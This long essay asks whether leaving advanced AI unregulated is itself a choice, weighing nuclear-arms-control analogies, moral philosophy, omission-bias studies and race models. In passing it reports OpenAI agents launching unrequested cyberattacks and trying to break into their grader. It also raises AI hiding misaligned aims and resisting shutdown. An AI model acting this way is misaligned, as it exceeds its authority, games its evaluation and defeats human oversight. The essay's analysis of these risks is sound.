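# Whether doing nothing about advanced AI is itself a consequential choice: the comparison with nuclear weapons and its limits

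## What doing nothing about advanced AI means, and why it is compared with the bomb

Private companies build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and governments have so far set few legal limits on how capable a system a company may train or release. Some scientists, officials and company heads argue that leaving things this way is itself a decision with its own risks. They compare AI to nuclear weapons, which governments also had to decide whether to control while the technology was new. Other people cite the same history to argue instead that their country should build AI faster. Both groups warn against "doing nothing", but they often mean different things by it.

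### Three meanings of "doing nothing"

"Doing nothing" about advanced AI most often means inaction, a government's knowing failure to adopt new limits on a technology while companies continue to develop it. The US federal government comes close to this in 2026. On 29 September, President Trump had six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact with provisions for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Courts can't enforce a moral commitment, so the accord is not a binding limit, which is a legally enforceable restriction on building, training or releasing AI systems. Its text does leave room for later "laws or regulations".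 A government that is inactive in this sense can still fund AI, buy it and promote it abroad.

A government might also neither limit AI nor prepare for it, which is a different failing. Preparing includes hiring people who can test AI systems, setting up channels for reporting accidents, and working out in advance which restrictions to impose in an emergency, none of which restricts a company. The White House did some of this preparation in 2026 when it set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, welcomed this step in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Critics who say Washington is doing nothing are therefore roughly right about binding federal limits but wrong about preparation, although a hotline is a small measure for a problem of this size.

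Not building the technology at all also has consequences. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits" or leaves it to authoritarian powers, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Three of OpenAI's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, raised a practical objection in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They wrote that because the cost of building falls every year and the number of builders keeps growing, stopping everyone would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might fail. All four men were building AI for a living when they wrote this, which is a good reason to examine their arguments closely but doesn't refute them.

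People in the debate often switch between these meanings. "We can't afford to do nothing" supports a legal limit on training if "nothing" means no limits, and a crash programme if "nothing" means not building. Someone's view on whether to build AI also doesn't determine their view on whether to limit it. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", but in the same essay he asks for legislation that would include speed limits on AI development. He already agrees that AI might cure many diseases, so pointing this out doesn't answer his case for limits.

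### What the companies are building

An advanced AI model is a very long list of numbers, called the model weights. To train it, a company runs enormous quantities of text and other data through specialised chips, gradually adjusting the weights until the model does its tasks well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without repeating the training, so their theft or publication is very hard to undo. "Compute" means the chips and processing used to train and run models. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable models of its time.

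Compute and model weights matter here because it might be possible to control them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. Several of them treat advanced chips much as nuclear policy treats fissile material, the uranium or plutonium needed to make a bomb. The aim is to monitor an input that every builder needs and few can produce. Some of the proposals would also guard model weights.

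Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task. In common usage, according to Hatz, artificial general intelligence (AGI) has roughly human-level abilities and superintelligence goes beyond them, but some official documents set the bar for AGI so high that the two barely differ. On the day of the accord, Basu reports, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage, so the government's term now covers ordinary chatbots too.

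As of December 2026 AI has not reached superintelligence in the strict sense, but it is far better than the best people in some fields. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859. He found the proof working with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, and within a day independent mathematicians had confirmed it with several different checking programs (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Amodei dates a sharp acceleration in AI to about the summer of 2026 and attributes it mainly to AI's growing ability to help build the next generation of AI. He also describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that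 carry out tasks on their own) launched cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to break into the system that graded them. No state owns or runs the firms building these systems, and the firms are very large. Basu cites reports that OpenAI was seeking new funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and that Anthropic's draft share prospectus included a warning to investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

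### What the nuclear control system consists of

Arms control means agreed limits between states on making, holding, testing or using weapons, while non-proliferation means stopping a weapon from spreading to new holders. The main non-proliferation agreement is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. Under it, five states that already had the bomb may keep it for the time being but must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament; every other member gives up nuclear weapons and gains access to peaceful nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) handles verification, or checking, through accounting and inspections, known as safeguards, that are meant to show whether anyone is diverting nuclear material to weapons. A treaty of 1963 bans nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, and a broader one of 1996 would ban them everywhere but has never entered into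 force. Washington and Moscow also agreed, in a series of treaties, to cap their largest arsenals. Parts of this system have weakened. New START, the last of those caps, expired in February 2026 with no successor, and that year's conference to review the NPT ended without an agreed text, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). The IAEA has also never been able to stop a determined state from leaving. North Korea expelled its inspectors and quit the agency in 1994, according to Quartz.

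### How the comparison entered public debate

Scholars had compared AI with the bomb for years before politicians did. Hatz's review includes a 2015 study by Katja Grace of the physicist Leó Szilárd, who tried in the 1930s to persuade his colleagues to keep their research on nuclear fission secret. The turning point in public debate came in May 2023, largely because of frontier developers themselves.

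On 22 May that year the three OpenAI founders wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. Under their proposal, any project above a certain level of capability or compute would come under an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict how widely a company could deploy its model. They thought tracking compute and energy use might make this workable. Companies could start by following such rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then impose them. Projects below the threshold would stay free of licences and audits. OpenAI also suggested limiting how fast the capability of the leading systems could grow each year, similar to the speed limits that Anthropic's head would ask for three years later. Soon afterwards the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, backed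 the idea of an agency, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

Eight days after the OpenAI proposal came a statement of a single sentence. Its signers held that the whole world should make it a priority to keep AI from wiping out humanity, and they put that danger alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers put their names to it, by the count of Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. (Meta's leaders did not sign.)

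Taken literally, the sentence only ranks a danger and commits its signers to no particular policy. A person could sign it while believing that AI has nothing in common with a bomb except the number of people it might kill. The accompanying *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (Center for AI Safety, 2023) made a stronger comparison. In it, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit, said that people needed to talk about AI now in the way that nuclear scientists had talked about their own field before anyone had built a bomb. He added that the world had successfully cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war and should put the same effort into AI. His historical claim that this cooperation succeeded is open to dispute, especially after the expiries and failed conferences of 2026.

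Eighteen months later, the comparison with the bomb was used to argue for building advanced AI faster. The *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, was published that November with the unanimous support of its 12 members. The first of its 32 recommendations was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. (The Manhattan Project was the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War.) By AGI the commissioners meant systems that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", or superintelligence. They wanted multi-year government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also wanted the defence secretary to give the goods that AI depends on a "DX" rating, which puts a project's orders ahead of nearly everyone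 else's. This plan was much less like the original than its name suggests, because the wartime government ran its project itself and in secret, whereas here it would pay private firms to go faster. Axios (2025), which interviewed two of the commissioners, noted that neither the Trump administration nor Congress intended to regulate the industry much, so a push for speed met little resistance from regulators.

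On 28 February 2025 the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, called for a "Manhattan Project 2" at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the original project had enriched uranium, as reported in Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit*. He told reporters that it was critical for the United States to win "this race", according to the Nashville radio station WPLN. Much of his plan concerned electricity, with his department promoting nuclear power at Oak Ridge, mainly to supply AI. That November the president's order launching the Genesis Mission, a national programme to use AI in science, described a need for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" (Federal Register, 2025).

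One of the men beside Wright at Oak Ridge was Greg Brockman of OpenAI, who 21 months earlier had co-written the proposal for an IAEA for superintelligence. Someone can want his country to lead and also want inspectors without strict contradiction, but his doing both shows how little the comparison settles by itself. People who argue for restraint draw on the scientists' worries before the first bomb and the agencies and treaties that followed it, while people who argue for racing draw on the war years in between, when the American government feared a German bomb and built its own as fast as it could. Both groups cite real events, but the comparison alone gives neither group a reason to think that AI today resembles the years it chose more than the others.

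Some proposals draw on both. Hatz describes a 2025 strategy, with Hendrycks as lead author, to strengthen American competitiveness in AI and keep dangerous AI away from rogue actors. Rival powers would also deter each other from rushing to build superintelligence by threatening to attack the infrastructure it needs. The comparison has at least one use that belongs to neither camp. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares this with the power of the heads of frontier developers, who individually decide when to release models that could eventually harm millions of people. She makes clear that the likeness is imperfect, because the harm from an AI model comes later and through other people's misuse of it. Still, it is a useful reminder that when a government sets no limits, someone else makes these decisions.

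Most people in this dispute hold one of three positions. Some want binding limits now, while others oppose them because they expect such rules to do more harm than good or to let a rival take the lead. A third group wants governments to prepare now but restrict companies only if there is evidence of danger. They disagree first about whether inaction is a choice that makes a government answerable for the results. They also disagree about how nuclear controls came about, what those controls achieved, and whether AI is enough like the bomb for the same lessons to apply. Even if it is, two practical questions remain. Could anyone check that a rival was keeping to a limit on AI? And how far can treaties and national laws bind the private companies that build it?

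## In what sense inaction is a choice

A government that knows about a danger, could do something about it and does nothing has made a choice in the ordinary sense of the word. People who say this about AI usually also want to conclude that the government should act, which takes more argument. *The AI Trilemma*, a 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay by Sebastian Elbaum and Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations, is a recent example. Mallaby explained its argument that June in the Council's podcast interview *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"*. American policymakers want to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and keep innovation alive, but these goals partly conflict, and he thinks piecemeal measures can't reconcile them. He wants a federal authority that would have to test every frontier model and could forbid its release, much as the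 Food and Drug Administration does with medicines.

Mallaby argues that Washington has already suffered from not having such an authority. The Biden administration settled for voluntary commitments, and the Trump administration let that work lapse. Then in April 2026 officials realised that Mythos, a new Anthropic model, could carry out cyberattacks serious enough to threaten the financial system. They delayed its release, later allowed a wider one, and then told Anthropic to withdraw it, but took no action against a powerful hacking model from OpenAI. The episode is good evidence that a government without rules may still intervene, and do so erratically. It is weaker evidence that a standing regulator would have done better, since an agency under the same president might have reversed itself in the same way.

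Taken apart, the claim that inaction is a choice, and that governments should therefore act, has four steps:

1. Outcomes differ depending on whether the government acts.
2. The government knows this and refrains.
3. Its omission deserves judgement by the same standard as an act.
4. Therefore it should act.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose a licensing law would prevent ten deaths from the misuse of AI but cause fifteen by delaying new medicines. The outcome depends on the government, officials know it, and their critics hold them as responsible for the ten deaths as if they had caused them. They still shouldn't pass the law. The argument needs another premise, that at least one available measure is better than leaving things alone once its drawbacks are counted. Anyone making the argument also has to say which measure they mean, because testing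 models before release might be better than inaction even if a ban on training them would be worse.

### If others would build it anyway

Outcomes probably don't depend on any one government if others would build the same systems anyway. Mallaby argues that AI would keep advancing even if Google closed its AI work tomorrow, and an American official could say the same of the United States. Mallaby thinks only governments could slow the race, and that it would probably take both Washington and Beijing.

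The official would be partly right. If the United States alone halted frontier development, the frontier would stay roughly where it was until Chinese developers passed it. Mallaby put them eight months behind in June 2026 and allowed that the gap might widen to 12 or even 15. On those figures, a complete American halt might delay the frontier by 8 to 15 months, or somewhat longer if Chinese firms have been learning from American models, and the United States would lose its lead. That's a real delay, but not a long one for such a drastic measure. Rules about what companies may sell at home depend much less on what other countries do, since a test that keeps a faulty system out of American hospitals protects American patients whatever China builds.

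The same reasoning weakens the common argument that limits on advanced AI would prevent cures for diseases. If other countries would build advanced AI regardless, they would also find the cures, so limits in one country could delay them but not prevent them.

The case is harder if neither government can slow AI alone but the two could do it together. Each can truthfully say that its own inaction changes nothing, although their combined inaction determines the outcome. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. His reasoning doesn't oblige a government to act alone, but it does make "they would never agree" a poor excuse for a government that hasn't asked. Washington and Moscow agreed on non-proliferation in the 1960s, whatever that agreement later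 achieved.

### Knowing and refraining

Political scientists have long treated inaction as part of policy. Thomas Dye's widely used textbook defined public policy as "whatever governments choose to do or not do". McConnell and 't Hart (2019) quote him in *Inaction and public policy* and complain that their field has still mostly studied what governments do. They count something as inaction only if policymakers had a plausible alternative. A government that lets inflation erode welfare payments is inactive, because it could easily raise them, but a government that doesn't abolish all social services overnight is not, because that isn't a plausible option. By this test, the US government is inactive in not requiring tests of frontier AI models, as it has long required tests of drugs, but not in allowing computers.

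Their definition also covers things that officials never thought about, so some inaction isn't a choice. McConnell and 't Hart divide inaction by its causes into calculated, ideological, imposed, reluctant and inadvertent, and American AI policy offers likely examples of most of these. People who want more evidence before restricting AI have calculated that waiting is better. Mallaby describes the Trump administration's early approach as totally laissez-faire, which is ideological. Defenders of the Biden administration say that Congress would never have passed a law, in which case Congress imposed the inaction. Inaction is reluctant when officials want to act but have no tool that works, as would be the case for a regulator without a reliable test for dangerous models. Inadvertent inaction fits Mallaby's account of sitting in rooms with Trump officials who could explain at length how to stay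 ahead of China but had nothing to say about criminals getting hold of powerful models.

Calculated and ideological inaction are plainly choices. When someone blocks a law, the choice is at least partly theirs, although Mallaby thinks blaming Congress is just another way of saying that politicians lacked the will. Officials who lack tools today may have chosen not to develop them earlier. Those who never noticed a problem may be negligent, but they didn't knowingly refrain from acting. Officials can't easily claim they never noticed AI risk in general, since the heads of leading developers publicly compared it to nuclear war in 2023, but they may honestly have missed a particular danger. McConnell and 't Hart warn that people will often dispute which of these causes explains a given case of inaction.

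People can prevent action without openly refusing it. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, who studied frustrated anti-poverty campaigns in Baltimore, used the term "non-decisions" for cases in which those with power keep a grievance from reaching officials for a decision. Non-decisions are hard to prove because the main evidence for them is silence, which can have innocent causes. The concept also describes AI rather badly, since presidents, legislators and company heads now argue constantly about whether to limit it. It may fit narrower questions that get little attention, but someone would have to show who kept them off the agenda.

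### When the rule stays and the world moves

Governments that have already legislated can also be inactive, by failing to update their laws. The political scientist Jacob Hacker, writing about American social policy in 2004, popularised the term "policy drift" for a change in a rule's effects that happens because the world has changed and the rule hasn't. He found that the main welfare programmes had survived conservative attacks largely intact but protected people less well, because they hadn't kept up with changes in jobs and families. Opponents of a programme can find drift easier than repeal, since they only need to block updates.

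The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, shows how drift could happen with AI. As adopted, the Act gives developers of general-purpose models extra duties, including testing for serious risks, if a model poses "systemic risk". Regulators presume that it does if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Suppose that a dangerous capability took 3 × 10²⁵ calculations to produce in 2024, and that better methods cut the amount by two thirds each year. It would take 10²⁵ by 2025 and about 3.3 × 10²⁴ by 2026, well below the threshold. A model with the same dangerous capability would then escape the presumption, even though the law had not changed. Drift can also make a rule stricter, because ordinary models may cross the threshold as chips get cheaper and companies use more of them.

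The drafters foresaw that the threshold might miss dangerous models, so they gave the European Commission power to adjust it and to designate individual models below it. If officials there saw dangerous models falling below the threshold and used neither power, they would be choosing not to act, even with one of the world's most detailed AI laws in force.

### No neutral starting point

Governments shape AI even when they are said to be "doing nothing" about it. They enforce the contracts under which companies sell it, decide who pays when a product injures someone, buy AI for their own use, and control exports of the chips it runs on. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, calls the race between AI companies and the race between the United States and China unregulated in any meaningful sense. Yet Washington's resistance to individual states' attempts to regulate,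 which he also notes, is itself a deliberate intervention.

The federal government probably influences AI far more through laws, purchases and access to chips than through research grants, although the effects of the first three are harder to measure. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power*, the government put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research and development in the 2025 fiscal year, while American private investment in AI passed $109 billion in 2024. The public sum, which excludes defence, is about 3% of the private one.

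People who want limits on AI can point out that a government already shaping it can't defend itself by saying that it has stayed out. But if every policy is a choice, including the ideal one, then calling the present policy a choice is no criticism of it. Critics need to compare it with something else. A useful reference point is the default path, which is what would happen if no government changed its present rules, subsidies and purchases, provided nobody mistakes that path for a world without government or assumes that it is fairer than the alternatives because it is already in place.

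### Doing harm and allowing it

Many people think it is worse to do harm than to allow it. The English philosopher Philippa Foot imagined a driver hurrying to save five people from drowning. The driver may leave another person unrescued on the way, but may not reach the five by running over someone trapped on the road. One person dies in either case, but it seems to matter whether the driver kills that person. In 1975 the American philosopher James Rachels gave examples in which the difference seems to disappear. One man drowns his young cousin in the bath to get an inheritance. Another plans to do the same, but the boy slips and hits his head, and the man stands and watches him drown. Hardly anyone thinks the second man is much better than the first. Rachels showed that allowing harm can be as bad as doing it, but not that it always is.

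If the distinction holds for governments, an inactive government can say in its defence that a company built the dangerous model, a criminal misused it, and the government merely failed to stop them. In *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?* (2005), the American law professors Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule reject this kind of defence. They argue that individuals can sometimes mind their own business but governments can't, because a government always has some policy towards the people it governs. When a court refuses to stop a factory from polluting a neighbour's air, it has given the factory a right to pollute. By the same reasoning, a state that lets companies release whatever models they like has given them legal permission to do so.

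Sunstein and Vermeule add that even if people can distinguish a government's acts from its omissions, the difference doesn't matter morally. One objection is that a state that executes murderers intends to kill, while a state that doesn't merely fails to deter some murders, which the murderers themselves decide to commit. Sunstein and Vermeule answer that regulators who reject a car-safety rule don't intend anyone's death either, and that this hardly excuses them. They conclude that if each execution prevented around 18 murders, as a study of 3,054 American counties had estimated, the state would be morally obliged to carry out executions. They assumed a deterrent effect for the sake of argument, and other scholars have given strong reasons to doubt the studies that reported one.

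Steiker (2005), in *No, Capital Punishment is Not Morally Required*, doesn't dispute the general premise that governments are a special kind of moral agent, but she objects to applying it to criminal punishment as well as civil regulation. An execution is a purposeful killing, whereas a state that deters too few murders is at most reckless, or knows that people will die without intending it. Punishment can also be unjust in ways that a count of deaths doesn't capture. If only the count mattered, Steiker argues, Sunstein and Vermeule couldn't explain why a state shouldn't punish offenders by harming their innocent relatives if that deterred enough crime. *Deontology, Political Morality, and the State* points to a similar argument against requiring proof of guilt beyond reasonable doubt, since that rule frees some people who will go on to hurt others.

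Most proposed limits on AI, such as licences, compulsory tests and caps on compute, are civil regulation, where Steiker accepts the premise. The difference between doing and allowing therefore does little to excuse an inactive government. Her objections do apply to measures that would harm people on purpose, such as an attack on a rival's data centres, which the strategy Hatz describes would have states threaten. Her distinction between purpose and knowledge also suggests that a government that lets a dangerous model out is less blameworthy than one that sets out to do damage, even if as many people die.

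Judging acts and omissions by the same standard also creates a difficulty for supporters of limits on AI. If a government is responsible for deaths it could have prevented by limiting AI, it is equally responsible for patients who die because a limit delayed their treatment.

### What experiments say about omissions

Psychologists call the tendency to treat harmful omissions more leniently than equally harmful acts omission bias. The best-known test is in Ritov and Baron's *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990). They asked people to imagine that flu would kill 10 in every 10,000 unvaccinated children, and that a vaccine would prevent the flu but kill some children itself. People then gave the highest number of vaccine deaths per 10,000 they would accept and still vaccinate their own child. Someone who cared only about the child's survival would accept any number up to 9. *Reference points and omission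 bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) reports that most gave answers well below that. Among the reluctant, the average was about 5, and some would accept no risk from the vaccine. The bias shrank sharply when the researchers told people that the children the vaccine would kill were the same ones who would have died of flu.

Later experiments complicated the evidence for omission bias. In *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, Connolly and Reb (2003) gave 103 students and 192 other adults a similar choice, with the risks of disease and vaccine balanced. A clear majority in both groups chose to vaccinate. The regret that people expected to feel if things went badly explained their choices better than a general preference for inaction, and it pushed some of them towards the vaccine. In *No evidence that omission and confirmation biases affect the perception and recall*, Jiménez, Mesoudi and Tehrani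 (2020) had 202 women imagine a child with identical symptoms caused by either a disease or a vaccine. The cause didn't affect how severe they rated the symptoms or how well they remembered them. That study didn't ask anyone to choose, so it is evidence only against some explanations of the bias.

*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (Yeung, Yay and Feldman, 2022) pooled 21 samples from 13 articles. On average, people were more lenient towards omissions than actions by 0.45 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77), a moderate effect. The effect was stronger when people judged blame and morality than when they made decisions, and there were some signs that journals had favoured positive results. Omission bias therefore probably exists, but it is a better guide to how voters will judge a government afterwards than to what officials will decide. People's roles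 may matter too. In an online study of 2,400 people described by Scientific American, participants chose between a 10% risk of death from flu and a 5% risk from a vaccine. Those playing a medical director who sets guidelines for many patients chose the vaccine more often than those choosing for themselves, though they were only playing a role and could not be sued.

These experiments can't show that a government that hesitates to limit AI is biased. Ritov and Baron told participants exactly how large both risks were, whereas nobody knows the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe or that a given law would prevent one. It also isn't clear which way the bias would push. It could make an official reluctant to regulate a new technology, but it could also make someone reluctant to develop one. *Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement* argues that people may give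 too much weight to the harm from introducing drugs that improve thinking and too little to the harm from going without them. An opponent of AI limits could make the same argument about AI.

### Comparing the options

Precaution is a natural response to so much uncertainty. Under the strong form of the precautionary principle, governments should act against serious harm even when nobody has established what causes it. Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that such action usually carries serious risks too, so the principle forbids both acting and not acting. In the death-penalty debate, for example, opponents of executions had argued that a state shouldn't wait for certainty before giving up a punishment with no proven deterrent effect. Sunstein and Vermeule suggested the reverse principle, that a state shouldn't wait for certainty before using the punishment if the evidence points towards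 deterrence.

Precaution against losing control of a superintelligence is a reason to limit AI development, but precaution against an authoritarian rival building one first may be a reason not to. Sunstein kept a narrower precautionary rule for catastrophes whose probability no one can estimate, but even under that rule, officials must consider a precaution's downsides, including any grave dangers it would create. They therefore still have to compare the options, among them waiting and acting later.

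The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a check on such comparisons in *The Reversal Test* (2006). It is meant to detect status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. This bias overlaps with omission bias, but one can occur without the other. Baron and Ritov report that when keeping things as they were required action, people favoured letting them change. The reversal test is to ask someone who thinks raising some quantity would be bad whether lowering it would be bad too. If they say yes, they should explain why the present level happens to be about right. If they can't, we have reason to suspect bias.

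In AI policy, the quantity might be how strictly the law controls the release of models. A legislator who opposes any tightening should say whether existing rules ought to be loosened, and if not, why today's mixture of old product law and new state rules is close to ideal. The legislator may have a good answer, since changing rules is disruptive and companies have planned around the present ones. But the legislator should also say whether to preserve the wording of the rules or the safety they provide, because as AI improves, the same wording can provide less safety. Supporters of a limit should likewise be able to explain why they wouldn't make it twice as strict.

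## The case for binding limits now

Advocates of immediate binding limits have to show that at least one such limit would be better than leaving AI alone. Their most general argument, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), is about technology as a whole.

### If the bomb had been easy to make

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are useful technologies, grey ones do both good and harm, and a black one would by default destroy the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes more to luck than to caution, and a ball cannot be put back once it is drawn.

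Nuclear bombs need enriched uranium or plutonium, which are so hard to produce that only states have built such bombs. In his best-known example, Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could release the same energy by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. The first physicists to study fission had no guarantee that a bomb would be difficult to build. With "easy nukes", a few of the many people able to destroy a city would do it. If one person in ten million would use such a weapon, the chance that anybody would use it is about 1% when 100,000 people can make one, and over 99.9% when 80 million can.

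The world is badly placed to prevent this because it is in what Bostrom calls a "semi-anarchic default condition". Governments can't reliably stop small groups from committing crimes in secret, and nobody can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict. People's motives also vary so much that some would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He hypothesises that unless the world leaves this condition, continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people.

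Bostrom describes other dangers too, such as weapons that reward whichever power strikes first, and experiments whose risks the scientists don't suspect. AI could pose dangers like all of these. Published model weights might let anyone design a pathogen, two governments might each fear that the other will get superintelligence first, and a developer might lose control of a system it thought was safe.

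He claims only that nobody should be confident that the hypothesis is false. His main remedies are drastic: much stronger global governance, and surveillance good enough to catch anyone preparing mass destruction. He accepts that a tyrant could abuse both. Supporters of limits on AI hope to avoid having to choose between the risk of mass destruction and the risk of tyranny by acting while governments can still control frontier models through the supply of chips. If ordinary computers could one day train a dangerous model, a government would have to watch everyone who owned a computer.

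### Why careful companies might still race

A frontier developer that spends another year testing its next model because it thinks the model needs it may lose customers, investors and staff to its rivals. If it drops out, it leaves the field to companies that worry less about safety. Competition therefore pushes each company to go faster than it thinks safe, and no company can end the race by stopping on its own. A government that sets no limits is in effect choosing to let the race continue, even if no official wants it.

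Some invented numbers show when this argument works. Suppose two companies can each be careful or fast. If both choose the same, each gains 60. If only one is fast, it gains 100 and the other gains 20. A catastrophe leaves both with nothing. Under moderate danger, the chance of catastrophe is zero if both are careful, 10% if one is fast and 20% if both are. Under severe danger, the chances are zero, 50% and 75%. One company's average gains are then:

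| What the companies do | Moderate danger | Severe danger |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 60 | 60 |
| It is fast, its rival careful | 90 | 50 |
| It is careful, its rival fast | 18 | 10 |
| Both are fast | 48 | 15 |

When the danger is moderate, a company does better by moving fast whatever its rival does, although both would gain more if both were careful, so they need an enforceable rule. When the danger is severe, moving fast is the better choice only if the rival does too, so each would gladly be careful if it could trust the other. The race should therefore take less force to stop as the danger grows, provided the companies believe the danger is real.

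AI Impacts, a research group, makes a similar point about the real industry. Many people are building AI very fast, but this doesn't prove that speed is in their interest, and a company that says it has no choice should have to show it. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a formal model in which the danger can grow with the number of teams, the hostility between them, and how much they know about each other's progress. Openness without binding limits might therefore make a race worse.

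### Profit, rivalry and the power to stop

Advocates of limits disagree about what drives the race to build advanced AI. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025), a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, blames both companies and governments. In his account, companies hope to capture a large share of the world's $100 trillion annual output by replacing workers, while governments fear a rival's military advantage. He calls the race our "implicit choice". He wants governments to prevent AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence at or above the level of the best humans. Companies could still build powerful tools that lack one of the three, and he thinks these could provide the benefits people want.

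Aguirre mainly proposes a hard cap on the compute that anyone may use to train or run a model, which chipmakers could help enforce through security features in the chips. He would also make developers of the most dangerous systems pay for any harm, even if they had taken reasonable care. Liability would do little to prevent the worst outcomes he fears, because no company could pay for them, so his case depends mostly on the caps. He argues that people can't control something they can neither understand nor predict. This is too broad as stated, since a beginner can't predict a chess computer's moves but can easily switch it off. It would be harder to switch off a system that could foresee the attempt and had reasons to prevent it.

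The historian Niall Ferguson worries more about war. He writes that Washington took "a conscious decision not to regulate AI", and cites a March 2026 framework in which the White House told Congress not to create any new federal body to regulate it. Ferguson compares the American lead in AI to the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the bomb. He fears that China might seize control of Taiwan's chip industry before Washington can exploit its advantage. He wants AI companies to make a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public, and the United States and China to agree to keep models as capable as Mythos from spreading.

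Ferguson expects China to negotiate because it is behind. China may well have an interest in doing so, but in his main precedent, Soviet leaders weren't ready to discuss limits on their arsenals until they had caught up. Time is also short for a non-proliferation agreement. Ferguson quotes Anthropic's estimate that others would match Mythos within six to 18 months, and he thinks OpenAI may already have done so.

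The journalist Garrison Lovely argues that stopping the AI race is entirely possible and that business interests are the main obstacle. In October 2026 the online magazine AI Frontiers published an excerpt from his book *Obsolete* under the headline *The AI Arms Race Is Not Inevitable. It's Just Profitable.* Lobbying against AI rules fits his account. Ferguson says that Leading the Future, a political fund supported by Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, raised more than $125 million in a year and argues that such rules would help China get ahead.

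The lobbying doesn't show that the fear of China is unfounded. But if profit is the main cause, one government can do a good deal without Beijing's consent by changing what is profitable at home. A real contest with China doesn't rule out regulation either. An article in Lawfare accepts that American superiority in AI brings some benefits, but argues that they don't justify exempting AI from the weighing of benefits and drawbacks that every other technology receives.

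### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for binding limits is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026. Its six authors, including former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, present a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They offer it as a recommendation rather than a prediction.

In the story, a president elected in 2028 has several options, which Kokotajlo explained in the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The D in Plan D stands for "do nothing" or "default". Companies automate their own research as fast as they can and work with the government to put AI in charge of military tasks. Plan C adds safety rules, but only ones that delay development by a few months, because the government still wants to beat China. Under Plan B, the government also tries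 to sabotage Chinese AI. Plan S shuts down frontier development, and Aaron Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty for doing this. Kokotajlo and his co-authors have some sympathy for Plan S but doubt that it would last.

They consider the racing plans unsafe mainly because the plans leave too little time to solve alignment, the problem of making AI reliably share human aims. A capable system with the wrong aims might hide them until nobody could correct it, so tests could miss the failures that matter most. Developers might also have to stop several times and start again with a different design. Kokotajlo thinks that under current conditions AI is more likely than not to turn against people. He fears that even if it didn't, one to three companies could gain enormous power, the balance between nations could shift fast enough to start a world war, and nearly everyone could lose their job.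 He worries less about misuse by criminals and terrorists, except with biological weapons.

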